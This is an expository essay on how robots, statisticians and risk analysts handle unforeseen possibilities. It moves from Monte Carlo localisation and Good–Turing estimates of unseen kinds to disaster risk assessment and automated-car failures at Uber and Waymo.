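Rhino's grid of positions always leaves some probability everywhere, so a kidnapped robot can eventually recover. Its successor, Monte Carlo localisation, needs less computation because it represents the belief by a limited number of possible positions, called particles. After every reading, the software copies the particles that fit well and drops those that fit badly, so they soon lie close together. If they are in the wrong place, no particle is left near the robot's true position, and Bayes' rule cannot restore one.

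The remedy in *Probabilistic Robotics* is to replace some of the guesses with random positions from the map. This amounts to assuming a small chance of kidnapping at every step. To decide how many to replace, the software monitors how probable the readings are under the current guesses. It keeps a fast average, which follows recent readings closely, and a slow one, which reflects the long run. The probability of replacing each guess is:

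max(0, 1 − fast average ÷ slow average)

If recent readings fit as well as usual, the ratio of the fast average to the slow one is at least 1 and the software adds no random guesses. If the fast average falls to 0.3 while the slow one is still 0.6, the formula gives 1 − 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, so about half of the new guesses are random.

The open-source robot software collection ROS includes a localisation program, Beluga, that moves the fast average a tenth of the way towards each new value and the slow average a thousandth of the way. Suppose the likelihood of the readings has long been 0.6, and drops to 0.2 when somebody carries the robot away. After 13 updates, the fast average is about 0.30 and the slow one about 0.59, so nearly half of the guesses are random. A random guess may land near the true position, fit the readings well and multiply. Thrun and colleagues show this method working on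 a legged robot in a soccer tournament, where referees often pick up and move robots.

This remedy detects a sudden loss of fit without needing to know the cause. But if the cause is a permanent change to the building, the slow average eventually falls too, and the poor fit becomes the baseline. In the example, if the likelihood stays at 0.2 for 3,000 updates, the proportion of random guesses drops to about 9%. The random positions also come from the map, so they can't help a robot that somebody has carried into a new wing missing from the map.

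### What robots do about changed maps now

The museum experiments are more than 25 years old, but their methods are still in use. Nav2, the navigation software for the current version of ROS, includes a form of Monte Carlo localisation that works in a "given known map". Nav2's *AMCL* page says it was largely carried over from the previous version of ROS, "without any algorithmic changes". The example settings in Nav2's *Configuring AMCL* give random noise the same weight as the expected reading, but turn off both the random guesses and an option for skipping suspect beams.

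In *Lifelong Localization in Dynamic Indoor Environments Combining Odometry with Sparse Distance Sampling*, Bilevich, Buber and Halperin (2026) present a method for locating kidnapped robots in buildings that change. It takes 16 distance readings and keeps every position on the map that agrees with enough of them. Using measurements from real buildings, they set "enough" at 80% for positions within about a metre of a wall and 70% elsewhere, where there is more room for people and furniture to get in the way. They prove that the method will report a position close to the true one even in a changing building, provided that it has correctly learned what the changes are like. If it hasn't, it can discard the robot's true position. This can happen in the middle of a room, where at least 12 of the 16 readings must agree with the map, if new partitions spoil half of them.

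Ranjbar Divkoti and Aguiar (2026), in *Monte Carlo-Based Indoor UAV Localization in Dynamic Environments*, combined three older allowances (the four-part sensor model, the rejection of suspect readings and the random guesses) on a small drone with only four distance sensors. In simulations with moving obstacles, their method's average errors were between 4.5 and 5.2 centimetres, compared with 12.3 centimetres for ordinary Monte Carlo localisation. In real flights, in a space of about 2.1 by 1.6 metres, its average errors were between 6.4 and 7.7 centimetres.

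The drone also has a milder form of the entropy filter's weakness. It judges readings against its previous estimate of its position, so if that estimate is badly wrong, it may reject all four. The software then has no new likelihood to average and adds no random guesses. Ranjbar Divkoti and Aguiar report that this rarely happened in their experiments, and they suggest that after rejecting all four readings several times in a row, the drone should accept them all again for a while.

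A kidnapped robot can also stop and search the whole map. *Tackling the Kidnapped Robot Problem via Sparse Feasible Hypothesis Sampling* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this with a single laser scan. In two indoor settings, the method's success rate was about 27 percentage points higher than that of the best alternative, and in most comparable cases it took no more than 1.6 seconds. That is much faster than the roughly four minutes Rhino needed, although the tests were different. The method still compares the scan with a known map.

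Some newer systems revise the map itself, which is closer to the third defence of probabilistic modelling than to adding noise. *Object- and Task-Aware Active Perception for Safe Navigation of Mobile Manipulators* (2026) describes a robot that visited an office four times and kept its map between visits. When somebody moved a shelf, the new observations conflicted with the map and the robot's uncertainty about that area rose, so it inspected the area again, corrected the map and planned a new path. The demonstration is encouraging, but it involved one office and an object that the robot's sensors could see.

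A robot that builds its map as it moves still relies on assumptions. Senanayake (2024), in *The Role of Predictive Uncertainty and Diversity in Embodied AI*, notes that such methods do not typically account for hidden areas or for conditions unlike those the system learned from. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), accepts that autonomous robots will inevitably meet situations that nobody can fully specify in advance. It still teaches Bayesian and particle filtering as core techniques, alongside methods that learn from data.

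### Passing visitors and permanent glass

The museum robots show that a probabilistic model can leave out dozens of people who block most of a robot's sensor readings and still guide the robot for days. The strongest form of the critics' case is therefore wrong. Their weaker claim, that such models can fail without an extra safeguard, is better supported, since Rhino's model needed a filter as well as its noise term.

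These allowances work well when a disturbance is brief, affects only some readings, and has effects unlike those of anything on the map. The distance filter also relied on the fact that people shorten readings. Thrun and colleagues point out that no such rule exists for camera images or for the removal of an object from a room. In those cases, a filter that rejects every unexpected reading may leave a lost robot unable to recover.

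A permanent glass door, which produces the same lidar readings as an open doorway, meets none of these conditions. The distance filter would keep the readings because they are not too short, and the fast average would not fall because the readings fit "open" well.

Allowing for more random noise in the model only delays the crash, just as assuming a worse sensor did earlier. Suppose the designers follow Nav2's example and give random noise half the weight, and that noise is equally likely to produce a "clear" or an "obstacle" reading. Each clear reading then multiplies the odds by 7/3 instead of nine, and the robot drives into the glass after six readings instead of three.

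A better test could show that the allowances cover more than this. Engineers would have to finalize a robot's software and settings before somebody else changed the building in ways the engineers had not considered. Some changes should be permanent, and some should resemble things already on the map. The test should count collisions as well as errors in position, and compare the robot with an identical one whose map includes the changes. If the two did about equally well in many buildings, the allowances would deserve much more trust. The studies from 2025 and 2026 don't test this, because the drone's designers chose its obstacles, and Bilevich and colleagues' guarantee depends on having learned the right kind of change.

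Even a robot that passed the test would be safe only against the kinds of changes the test included. Its owner would still need to know how often a new building contains something the test left out.

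## Can the chance of the unforeseen be estimated?

People may be able to estimate how often unforeseen possibilities turn up, even though nobody can describe them in advance. A birdwatcher in a new country can't name the species they have yet to see, but if half of this week's sightings were new to them, they can expect plenty more new species next week. An estimate like this would help the robot's designers, who have so far had to guess how much probability to reserve for "other".

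Statisticians have a good method for cases where surprises are frequent and mostly harmless. The disagreement is about rare disasters, where records are short and experts have often been too sure that their lists were complete.

### Counting the kinds seen once

The mathematician Alan Turing suggested the basic formula, and Good (1953), in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, published it with a proof. It applies to any sample that people can sort into kinds, such as animals into species. If there are n observations and n₁ of the kinds appear exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate is:

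P(next observation is of a new kind) ≈ n₁ ÷ n

The word "bananas" shows why this works. If someone shuffles its seven letters and deals them out, the last letter will be new only if it is the b or the s, because every other letter occurs more than once. The chance of that is 2/7.

The general proof is short. Suppose that kind i has probability pᵢ on each draw and that the draws are independent. For the last of n draws to be the first appearance of kind i, that kind must be absent from n − 1 draws and then turn up. Adding this up over all kinds gives:

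P(last draw is new) = Σ pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹

A kind appears exactly once if it turns up on any one of the n draws and is absent from the rest. The expected number of such kinds is therefore:

E[n₁] = Σ n × pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹

This is exactly n times the previous sum, so n₁ ÷ n estimates the chance of something new without requiring us to know how many kinds exist or how common they are. Strictly, the result applies to the last draw, not the next one, but the difference is tiny in a long sample.

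In the early 1940s, the naturalist Steven Corbet spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya. He caught 9,031 butterflies of 620 species, according to R Documentation's guide to the data, *corbet*. His table in Fisher, Corbet and Williams (1943), *The Relation Between the Number of Species and the Number of Individuals*, shows 118 species with a single specimen. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next butterfly would belong to a species he had not yet caught is 118 ÷ 9,031, or about 1.3%.

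That figure is probably too high, because Corbet no longer collected every specimen of a species once he had 24, which left too few common butterflies in the sample. A less selective method, a light trap at Rothamsted in England, caught 15,609 moths of 240 species in four years. Of those species, 35 appeared only once, so the estimate is about 0.22%.

Corbet asked the statistician Ronald Fisher how many new species another two years of trapping would bring. Good and a colleague, Toulmin, later found a simple answer, which Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2015), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, explain. It takes the number of species seen once, subtracts the number seen twice, adds the number seen three times, and so on:

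118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + … − 12 + 6 = 75

For a future period t times as long as the past one, the formula multiplies the number of species seen i times by tⁱ. This works well up to t = 1 but fails beyond it. For four more years of trapping, t is 2, and the six species that Corbet caught 15 times would add 6 × 2¹⁵, or 196,608, new species to the estimate. Orlitsky and colleagues found versions that work for t up to a multiple of the logarithm of n, and proved that no method can do much better for every possible source. Because logarithms grow slowly, a record a thousand times as long as Corbet's would less than double that range.

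### A prior that leaves room for new kinds

A Bayesian can get a similar estimate from a prior. Good discusses an older formula by W. E. Johnson for a population with a known number of kinds, s. After n observations, a kind that has appeared r times has probability (r + k) ÷ (n + ks) of appearing next, where k is a positive constant.

Now let the number of kinds grow without limit while k shrinks, so that ks always equals some fixed number a. In the limit, a kind seen r times has probability r ÷ (n + a), and all the unseen kinds together have the rest:

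P(next observation is of a new kind) = a ÷ (n + a)

Statisticians call this model a Dirichlet process. When a is 10, the chance of something new is one half after ten observations and about 1% after a thousand. This chance depends only on a and the number of observations, whereas the Good–Turing estimate takes into account how many kinds have appeared just once. Good criticised Johnson's approach for ignoring this information.

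People can still use the data to choose *a*. The model Fisher fitted to the Rothamsted moths has a constant of about 40 that plays the same role as *a*. The chance that the next moth belongs to a new species is then 40 ÷ 15,649, or about 0.26%, close to the Good–Turing figure.

### Two hundred doorways

Suppose an engineer inspects the first 200 doorways at which the robot gets three clear lidar readings. In 190 the door is fully open, and in seven it is ajar with enough room to pass. Of the other three, one has a bead curtain, one a length of tape and one a paper streamer, all of which the robot can push through. Three kinds of doorway have appeared exactly once, so the Good–Turing estimate is 3 ÷ 200, or 1.5%.

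The engineer might use a Dirichlet process instead. If its concentration parameter, a, is about 0.8, the expected number of kinds in 200 doorways is five, which matches the record. The chance of a new kind at the next doorway is then 0.8 ÷ 200.8, or about 0.4%.

If every new kind meant a collision, the expected utility of driving on would be about −0.65 with the Good–Turing estimate and +0.46 with the Dirichlet process. From the same record, the robot would therefore wait if it used the Good–Turing estimate and drive on if it used the Dirichlet process.

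Neither estimate is precise with so few one-off cases. The engineer could easily have found one or five by chance, which would have made the Good–Turing estimate 0.5% or 2.5%. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the average squared error of the Good–Turing estimate is at worst about 0.61 ÷ n. For 200 doorways, that allows a typical error of up to 5.5 percentage points. To guarantee a typical error of at most half a point whatever the source, the engineer would need to inspect about 24,000 doorways.

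*Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) studies this problem in small samples. In one example, someone asks a language model 15 times which oil producer is a close ally of the United States. The answers fall into six groups, three of which appear only once, so the Good–Turing estimate is 0.20. The true chance of a new answer in this set-up is 0.21. A Bayesian method with a Dirichlet prior gives 0.17, and the paper's own correction, which moves fragile estimates towards 0.5, gives 0.204. But if one of the three rare answers had appeared a second time, replacing one occurrence of the most common answer, the Good–Turing estimate would have dropped to 0.13.

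Small probabilities cause a further difficulty, because for a disaster the error matters relative to the true chance. If a robot has met 1,000 doors, all ordinary and open, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance of something new is zero, whether the true chance is one in a thousand or one in a million. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) notes that the relative error of the estimate may never shrink to zero, even with unlimited data. According to *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014), no other method can guarantee that its relative error will do so unless it makes assumptions about the source of the data.

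### What the counts assume

Both estimates assume that all the observations come from the same source and that its probabilities stay the same. Corbet warned that in temperate climates, a collection from one season usually can't represent another season. If the robot's owner moves it from an old office to a new one full of glass, an estimate based on the first 200 doorways doesn't apply to the new building.

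The estimates also depend on how people sort the observations. If the engineer groups the curtain, the tape and the streamer as "light things hanging in the way", nothing in the record appears exactly once and the Good–Turing estimate falls from 1.5% to zero. The record also covers only new things of an expected kind. Corbet's table can help estimate the chance of finding a new butterfly species, but not the chance of contracting a new disease. Similarly, the engineer's record covers objects in doorways, so it gives no indication that someone might tamper with the lidar.

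Many things can remain unseen even when the chance of meeting a new one is small. Efron and Thisted (1976) counted 31,534 different words in Shakespeare, of which 14,376 appear only once. They estimated that he knew at least 35,000 more, and concluded that the data could not be used to set an upper limit.

The formulas also don't distinguish harmful novelties from harmless ones. Everything new in the robot's first 200 doorways was harmless, but a closed glass door would count as one new kind too. If only one new kind in three led to a collision, a 1.5% chance of novelty would leave the expected utility of driving on at about +0.36, so the robot should go. The engineer can't learn from the counts what proportion of new kinds lead to collisions.

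Niven, in *Fishing for the Unknown Unknowns*, makes a bolder claim, that a form of Bayes' rule gives the probability of unknown unknowns directly from the data. The rule multiplies their prior by this ratio:

P(data | known and unknown influences) ÷ P(data | known influences)

The top line is the likelihood missing from the catch-all hypothesis. Niven suggests estimating it from recent data, and the bottom line from a controlled experiment or a comparable older record. Comparing the two can reveal that something has changed, but it does not give the probability of an influence that has not yet affected the data.

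### When the risk estimate itself may be wrong

For a disaster that has never happened, there are no observations to count. Analysts calculate its probability from a theory and a model instead. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a calculation gives only the probability of disaster if the argument behind it is sound. Writing X for the disaster and A for "the argument is sound", the full probability is:

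P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

In their example, a report concludes that the chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader gives it only a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed. The reader also thinks that the catastrophe would be unlikely even then, and puts its chance at one in 1,000. The sum is:

0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

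This is about one in a million, or a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong, so lowering the report's figure barely changes the result. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) says that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, at a conference in Oxford, spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a disastrous black hole. Replacing one in a billion with 10⁻⁴⁰ in the formula, with the other inputs unchanged, still gives about one in a million.

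Both of the other inputs need some basis. For the chance that an argument is flawed, Ord and colleagues look at several records of error:

- Journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000 papers in a large medical database. One analysis estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones.
- Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1–2% of drug administrations, although lives depend on it.
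- About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, mostly in rounding or copying.

The chance that an argument contains an error also depends on how many steps it has. A safety analysis for an earlier accelerator, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), took about 30 steps to conclude that the risk from one exotic form of matter was below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%.

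These records make one in 1,000 a reasonable starting point, but none of them comes from risk assessments, and a mistake doesn't always change the conclusion. The RHIC analysis treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would be around to observe its destruction. This flaw went unnoticed until the machine had been running for five years. When two researchers corrected it, they found an even lower limit on the risk, one in a trillion per year.

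The chance of disaster if the argument fails is much harder to estimate, as Ord and colleagues admit. They work backwards from the risk society might accept. With 6.5 billion people alive, an expected loss of 1,000 lives corresponds to a chance of about 1.5 in ten million that everyone dies. If the LHC's safety argument had a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15% to stay within that limit. They think it would be overly bold to assume so low a figure without further argument, but they offer no evidence for a higher one. Their calculation therefore shows what a safety case needs to establish, but it doesn't show that the collider was dangerous.

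A critic might object that the formula could be used to forbid any action, since nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will end the world. The paper's reply is that not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, so the two risks cancel out. This works for pencils, but with a new technology people have to judge whether the unknown risks of going ahead equal those of holding back.

A more constructive response is to add independent arguments. The LHC's safety report first argued that any black holes would evaporate. It then argued that stable ones would probably carry an electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have shown them to be harmless. Finally, it argued that even if this was wrong, dangerous black holes would have destroyed certain dense stars that astronomers can still see. For the safety case to fail, all three arguments would have to fail, which is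 less likely than one failing unless they share a mistake.

People have to estimate the remaining inputs by judgement. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that probabilities in risk management are often imprecise and disputed, and that analysts must derive them from experts' qualitative assessments. This is a fair defence of rough numbers if the experts have some sense of how much they may have missed.

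### Removing branches from a fault tree

Psychologists have tested whether people have that sense. Engineers estimate how likely a failure is using a fault tree, a diagram that divides the failure's possible causes into branches. In an experiment published in 1978 and reprinted as *Fault Trees* (2012), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein gave people a fault tree for a car that won't start. The full tree had seven main branches: the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism and "all other problems". Participants imagined 100 cars that wouldn't start and estimated how many belonged under each branch.

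Other participants got a tree with three of the main branches missing. They should have moved all the cases from the missing branches to "all other problems". Experienced mechanics raised that category by only about half as much as they should have, and people without their training did even worse. The mechanics knew that cars have ignition systems, for example, but they underestimated causes not shown on the page.

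The result suggests that people will assign too little probability to the catch-all hypothesis, "something else", even when the missing causes are familiar. The designers of a fault tree are likely to have more trouble with causes they have never encountered. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) points out that for new hazards such as nuclear power, somebody has to judge which branches to draw.

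Ignorance of what is missing may not explain the whole effect. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested several explanations and found that people underestimate the remainder largely because unlisted causes do not come to mind. Ambiguity also contributes, because people may reasonably place a missing cause under one of the remaining branches. For instance, a participant might remember ignition faults but count them under "starting system".

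Ben-Haim (2015), in *The Strange World of Human Decision Making*, suggests adding a "novel outcome" category and describing possible surprises in detail, because vivid descriptions tend to make events seem more probable. This uses one bias to counteract another, and it would probably raise estimates that are too low, but nothing in the method stops them from becoming too high.

### Constants, a bomb and reactors

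Later experiments can show how wrong physicists' earlier measurements were. In 1986, Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff compared past measurements of physical constants, including the speed of light, with later, more accurate values. Physicists had allowed for the sources of error they knew about, but the true value fell outside their error bars more often than it should have.

More recent physics has produced similar cases. Scientists often treat a result as a discovery when chance alone would produce it less than once in a million attempts. Hatfield (2022), in *Quantification of Unknown Unknowns in Astronomy and Physics*, notes that many such claims later failed for reasons other than chance. The OPERA experiment seemed to detect particles travelling faster than light, but it had problems with a fibre-optic cable and a clock. Another experiment, BICEP2, seemed to detect gravitational waves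 from the early universe, but its researchers had underestimated the effect of cosmic dust.

The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1 March 1954 is another example. The bomb's designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but it produced 15. Their model omitted the reactions of lithium-7, one of two forms of lithium in the fuel. According to Ord and colleagues, lithium-7 contributed most of the energy. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

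The designers' highest estimate was twice their lowest, but that range covered only uncertainty about the reactions in their model. They were experts in the underlying physics and knew that the stakes were high, but they still missed a reaction in a material they had chosen themselves.

In a probabilistic risk assessment, nuclear engineers trace the sequences of failures that could damage a reactor and add up their probabilities. They call uncertainty about what the analysis leaves out "completeness uncertainty", and distinguish it from uncertainty about the model's numbers or form. Engineers can separately estimate the effect of deliberate omissions. For omissions that nobody has identified, they rely on safety margins and extra barriers.

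The accident record gives some idea of the total risk. Hatfield, drawing on work by John Downer and M. V. Ramana, writes that reactor designers have sometimes claimed failure rates as low as one per million years of operation. By then the world's reactors had run for about 15,000 years in total, so at that rate the expected number of failures would be 0.015. Counting one reactor at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima, there had been five, or about one per 3,000 reactor-years.

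This is strong evidence against applying the one-in-a-million figure to the whole industry, but the gap reflects more than the unforeseen. Some of the lowest figures are for newer designs than the reactors that failed. Bad estimates for listed dangers and failures to act on known ones also account for part of the gap. The three Fukushima reactors, for example, failed after the same tsunami, and engineers already knew that tsunamis could strike that coast.

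### Widening the error bars on purpose

If published uncertainties are usually too small, scientists could enlarge them by an amount based on past mistakes. Hatfield compares two ways to do this for a quantity measured by several independent methods.

One method, which William Press proposed in 1996, treats each measurement as either right or completely wrong. A measurement is right with probability φ, and if it is wrong, the analysis ignores it. With two measurements, there are four cases: both are right, only the first is, only the second is, or neither is. The analysis averages over these cases and also uses Bayes' rule to estimate φ. When the measurements agree, the estimate of φ rises and the final error bar shrinks.

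José Luis Bernal and John Peacock proposed the other in 2018. Their method assumes that every measurement contains some information but may be off by an unknown amount and have an error bar of the wrong size. It estimates the typical size of these errors from how much the measurements disagree.

Neither method needs a description of what went wrong. In Hatfield's three physics examples, they usually made the main uncertainty about twice as large and extreme values many orders of magnitude more probable. The two methods' probabilities for those extreme values usually differed by about a factor of ten.

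One example is the rate at which colliding particles of light turn into matter. Combining three measurements of this rate in the usual way gives a 90% range that excludes the value predicted by the standard theory, which might suggest new physics. With either correction, the range includes that value. This caution is sensible because the three measurements disagree.

Another example had a clearer test. Hatfield asked how powerful a laser would have to be to produce more energy from nuclear fusion than it delivers. An illustrative estimate of 10 megajoules, give or take 1, produced these 90% ranges:

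| Method | 90% range, in megajoules |
|---|---|
| Usual Bayesian analysis | 9–12 |
| Press | 7–33 |
| Bernal and Peacock | 4–73 |

In December 2022, the National Ignition Facility in California achieved this with a laser pulse of about 2 megajoules. All three ranges missed this value, although the wider ones came closer. Hatfield had set 2 megajoules as the lowest possible value because a laser of that size had not yet succeeded, and had warned that even these methods could fail. A single case with an invented starting estimate cannot discredit the methods, but it shows that wider error bars can still be too narrow.

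In a simulated test, Hatfield replaced one of four measurements with a false one. Over 100 trials, the usual analysis got close to the true value 40% of the time, Bernal and Peacock's method 41% and Press's method 90%. Hatfield acknowledges that the test favoured Press's method, which assumes that each measurement is either sound or completely wrong, as was the case here. If all four measurements had shared the same mistake, their agreement would have raised the confidence that the methods assigned to the wrong answer. The robot's three lidar readings at a glass door agree because they share a mistake in this way.

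### What records can and can't provide

People can estimate the chance of something new well when new things are many and small, come from a stable source, and fit a definition of "new kind" that was settled in advance. New species and words meet these conditions, and many minor machine faults probably do too. If an engineer also records the damage from each new kind of fault, the average gives a rough idea of how much damage the next one is likely to do. That average is useful only while no single new fault is far worse than all the earlier ones.

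For rare disasters, researchers would have to pool many different risk assessments. Analysts would publish their lists of possible causes, with probabilities, before a project began. Other people would later record each failure, the harm it did and whether its cause was on the list. After enough projects, researchers could estimate how often risk assessments leave out something important and how often disaster follows, the two inputs that Ord and colleagues had to guess. Hatfield proposes a similar test for wider error bars, using blind predictions in many varied cases.

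To rule out a failure rate above one in 1,000 projects with 95% confidence, the record would have to include about 3,000 projects without a failure. For a rate of one per million reactor-years, it would have to cover three million reactor-years without a failure, 200 times as many as Hatfield counted. Engineers also keep changing their designs, so the early years of such a record might no longer apply by the end. Cars should provide a better test, because people drive so much that even quite rare events happen every year.

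## Does driving experience use up the unforeseen? Automated cars from 2018 to 2026

Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so something that happens once in a billion miles happens about nine times a day. If engineers correct an automated car's software after every surprise, the surprises that remain may become too rare to matter. Designers could then rely on driving enough miles instead of listing every possibility.

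Most of the evidence comes from two companies' cars. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018. Waymo's cars, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, have since driven many millions of miles without a human driver. Waymo has published crash rates much lower than those of human drivers, and has recalled its software several times.

### Six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with its own driving software, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's records in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated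 Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The software could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It predicted where the object would go by combining a typical goal for that label with the object's earlier positions. For example, it predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. But whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions. It assigned no goal to objects labelled "other", so it treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path.

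| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
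| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

None of these predictions had her crossing the road. Her successive positions would have shown that she was, but the software discarded them each time it reclassified her. At 1.5 seconds it treated her as a stationary object and planned to steer around her to the right, the direction she was walking.

The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph, when there was no longer room to steer around her. Uber had programmed it to delay emergency braking for one second so that false alarms would not make the car brake violently. During that second, the software was supposed to check the hazard or the operator was supposed to take over, but it gave the operator no warning. It then sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften a collision it could not prevent.

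A better prediction could have come early enough for the car to stop. Uber limited how hard the software could brake and how quickly the braking could build up. Within those limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop from 44.6 mph, so it had to start braking at least 2.1 seconds before reaching her. The sensors had detected her three and a half seconds before that. The one-second delay may also have mattered. Tempe police estimated that, without Uber's limits, the car could slow at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres. It had about 22 metres left when the delay began.

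### What the software left out

According to the NTSB's detailed description, the software gave pedestrians away from crosswalks no explicit goal, but it could still predict from their speed that they would cross the road if it had continuously detected them and labelled them as pedestrians. It never labelled the woman in Tempe as a pedestrian. The popular story that the software had no concept of a pedestrian away from a crosswalk is therefore too simple, although the NTSB did write that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

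The software could therefore represent a pedestrian crossing in the middle of a block, but not an object of uncertain identity doing the same. The catch-all label "other" did not help because the designers had tied it to a definite prediction that the object would stay where it was, which was often false. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes. This improves predictions for any object that is hard to label, not just people with bicycles.

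Jaywalking was an unknown unknown only relative to the software, since everyone who built the car had seen people cross a road away from a crosswalk. The NTSB criticised Uber for failing to manage a safety risk that the company had anticipated.

Uber's test cars had already driven that route about 50,000 times without exposing the problem. The company's records since September 2016 listed 37 other crashes and incidents in automated mode. Another vehicle hit the test car in 33 of these, and the test car did not hit a pedestrian in any of them. A familiar hazard can easily be missing from such a record if its dangerous version is rare or if operators usually step in before anything happens.

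The incomplete model was only one cause of the death. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. She had spent 34% of the driving time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked down again six seconds before impact and up about one second before it. The NTSB also blamed Uber's weak risk assessment, its poor supervision of operators and its failure to guard against the complacency that automation encourages. It listed two further factors, the pedestrian's crossing, which drugs may have affected, and Arizona's lax oversight of testing.

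Uber had also disabled a safeguard, the Volvo's own emergency braking, whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements. Its system avoided a collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but the simulation suggests that a much simpler system could have prevented the death. The Tempe crash is better evidence of the danger of relying on an incomplete model without a backup than of a limit on what can be learned from experience.

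### A pickup truck facing backwards

Waymo's first case comes closer to a true surprise. On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car drove into it. The tow truck did not stop, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions were minor and nobody was hurt.

When a company finds a safety defect, it files a recall report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, and gives its own account of the cause. For Waymo, which owns its cars, a recall usually means a software update. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), which covered 444 vehicles, the software could wrongly predict the motion of a towed vehicle that stayed at an angle instead of following directly behind the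 truck. The towed pickup was facing in a different direction from the one it was moving in. Waymo called such a configuration "exceptionally rare".

According to Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), the company had driven more than 10 million driverless miles by the time it filed the report. It began installing a correction nine days after the collisions. Learning from experience should work this way, and the lesson was well worth a minor collision. But the second collision also supports the warning by Lehman and colleagues that a whole fleet can share one mistake, because every car had the same software and the first car's accident did nothing to protect the second.

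### School buses and a new fault

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off, with its red lights flashing and its stop sign extended. In September 2025, Waymo cars that had stopped for such buses began driving off too soon.

The cause was an interaction between two features. Waymo had programmed its cars to avoid blocking "priority vehicles", including school buses, and this had caused no trouble of this kind until a software release changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that, based on the new predictions, a stopped Waymo sometimes drove on because it calculated that it was in the bus's way. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 citations for this behaviour and no collisions.

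The engineers had listed school buses, stop signs and the need to make way, but they evidently had not foreseen how a new prediction method would affect the car's handling of all three together. This is an example of Dietterich's ramification problem, that nobody can list all the consequences of an action. Here the action was a change to the car's own software. The change also complicates the case for learning from miles driven, because some of the experience Waymo had gathered with the old version no longer applied to the new one.

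Waymo finished installing its correction on 17 November 2025, but the violations continued. Austin's school district had documented 19 incidents, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, and The Robot Report describes five that came after Waymo had assured the district of a fix. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* puts the number of vehicles at 2,895 and reports that NHTSA found most of the known incidents happened after the correction.

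These later incidents may not have the same cause. Waymo's recall concerned cars that stopped and then moved off too early, while NHTSA defined the behaviour it was investigating as passing a bus at any stage of loading or unloading. Anyone counting new kinds of failure would have to decide whether a different software fault counts as a new kind when the car does the same thing.

### Floods and closed freeway lanes

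On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected that the water might be too deep to cross, but it slowed down and drove on. The model included the danger, and the error was in the car's action. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covered 3,791 vehicles, describes a temporary remedy that did not require the cars to handle floods better. Waymo stopped them from driving when and where fast roads were likely to flood.

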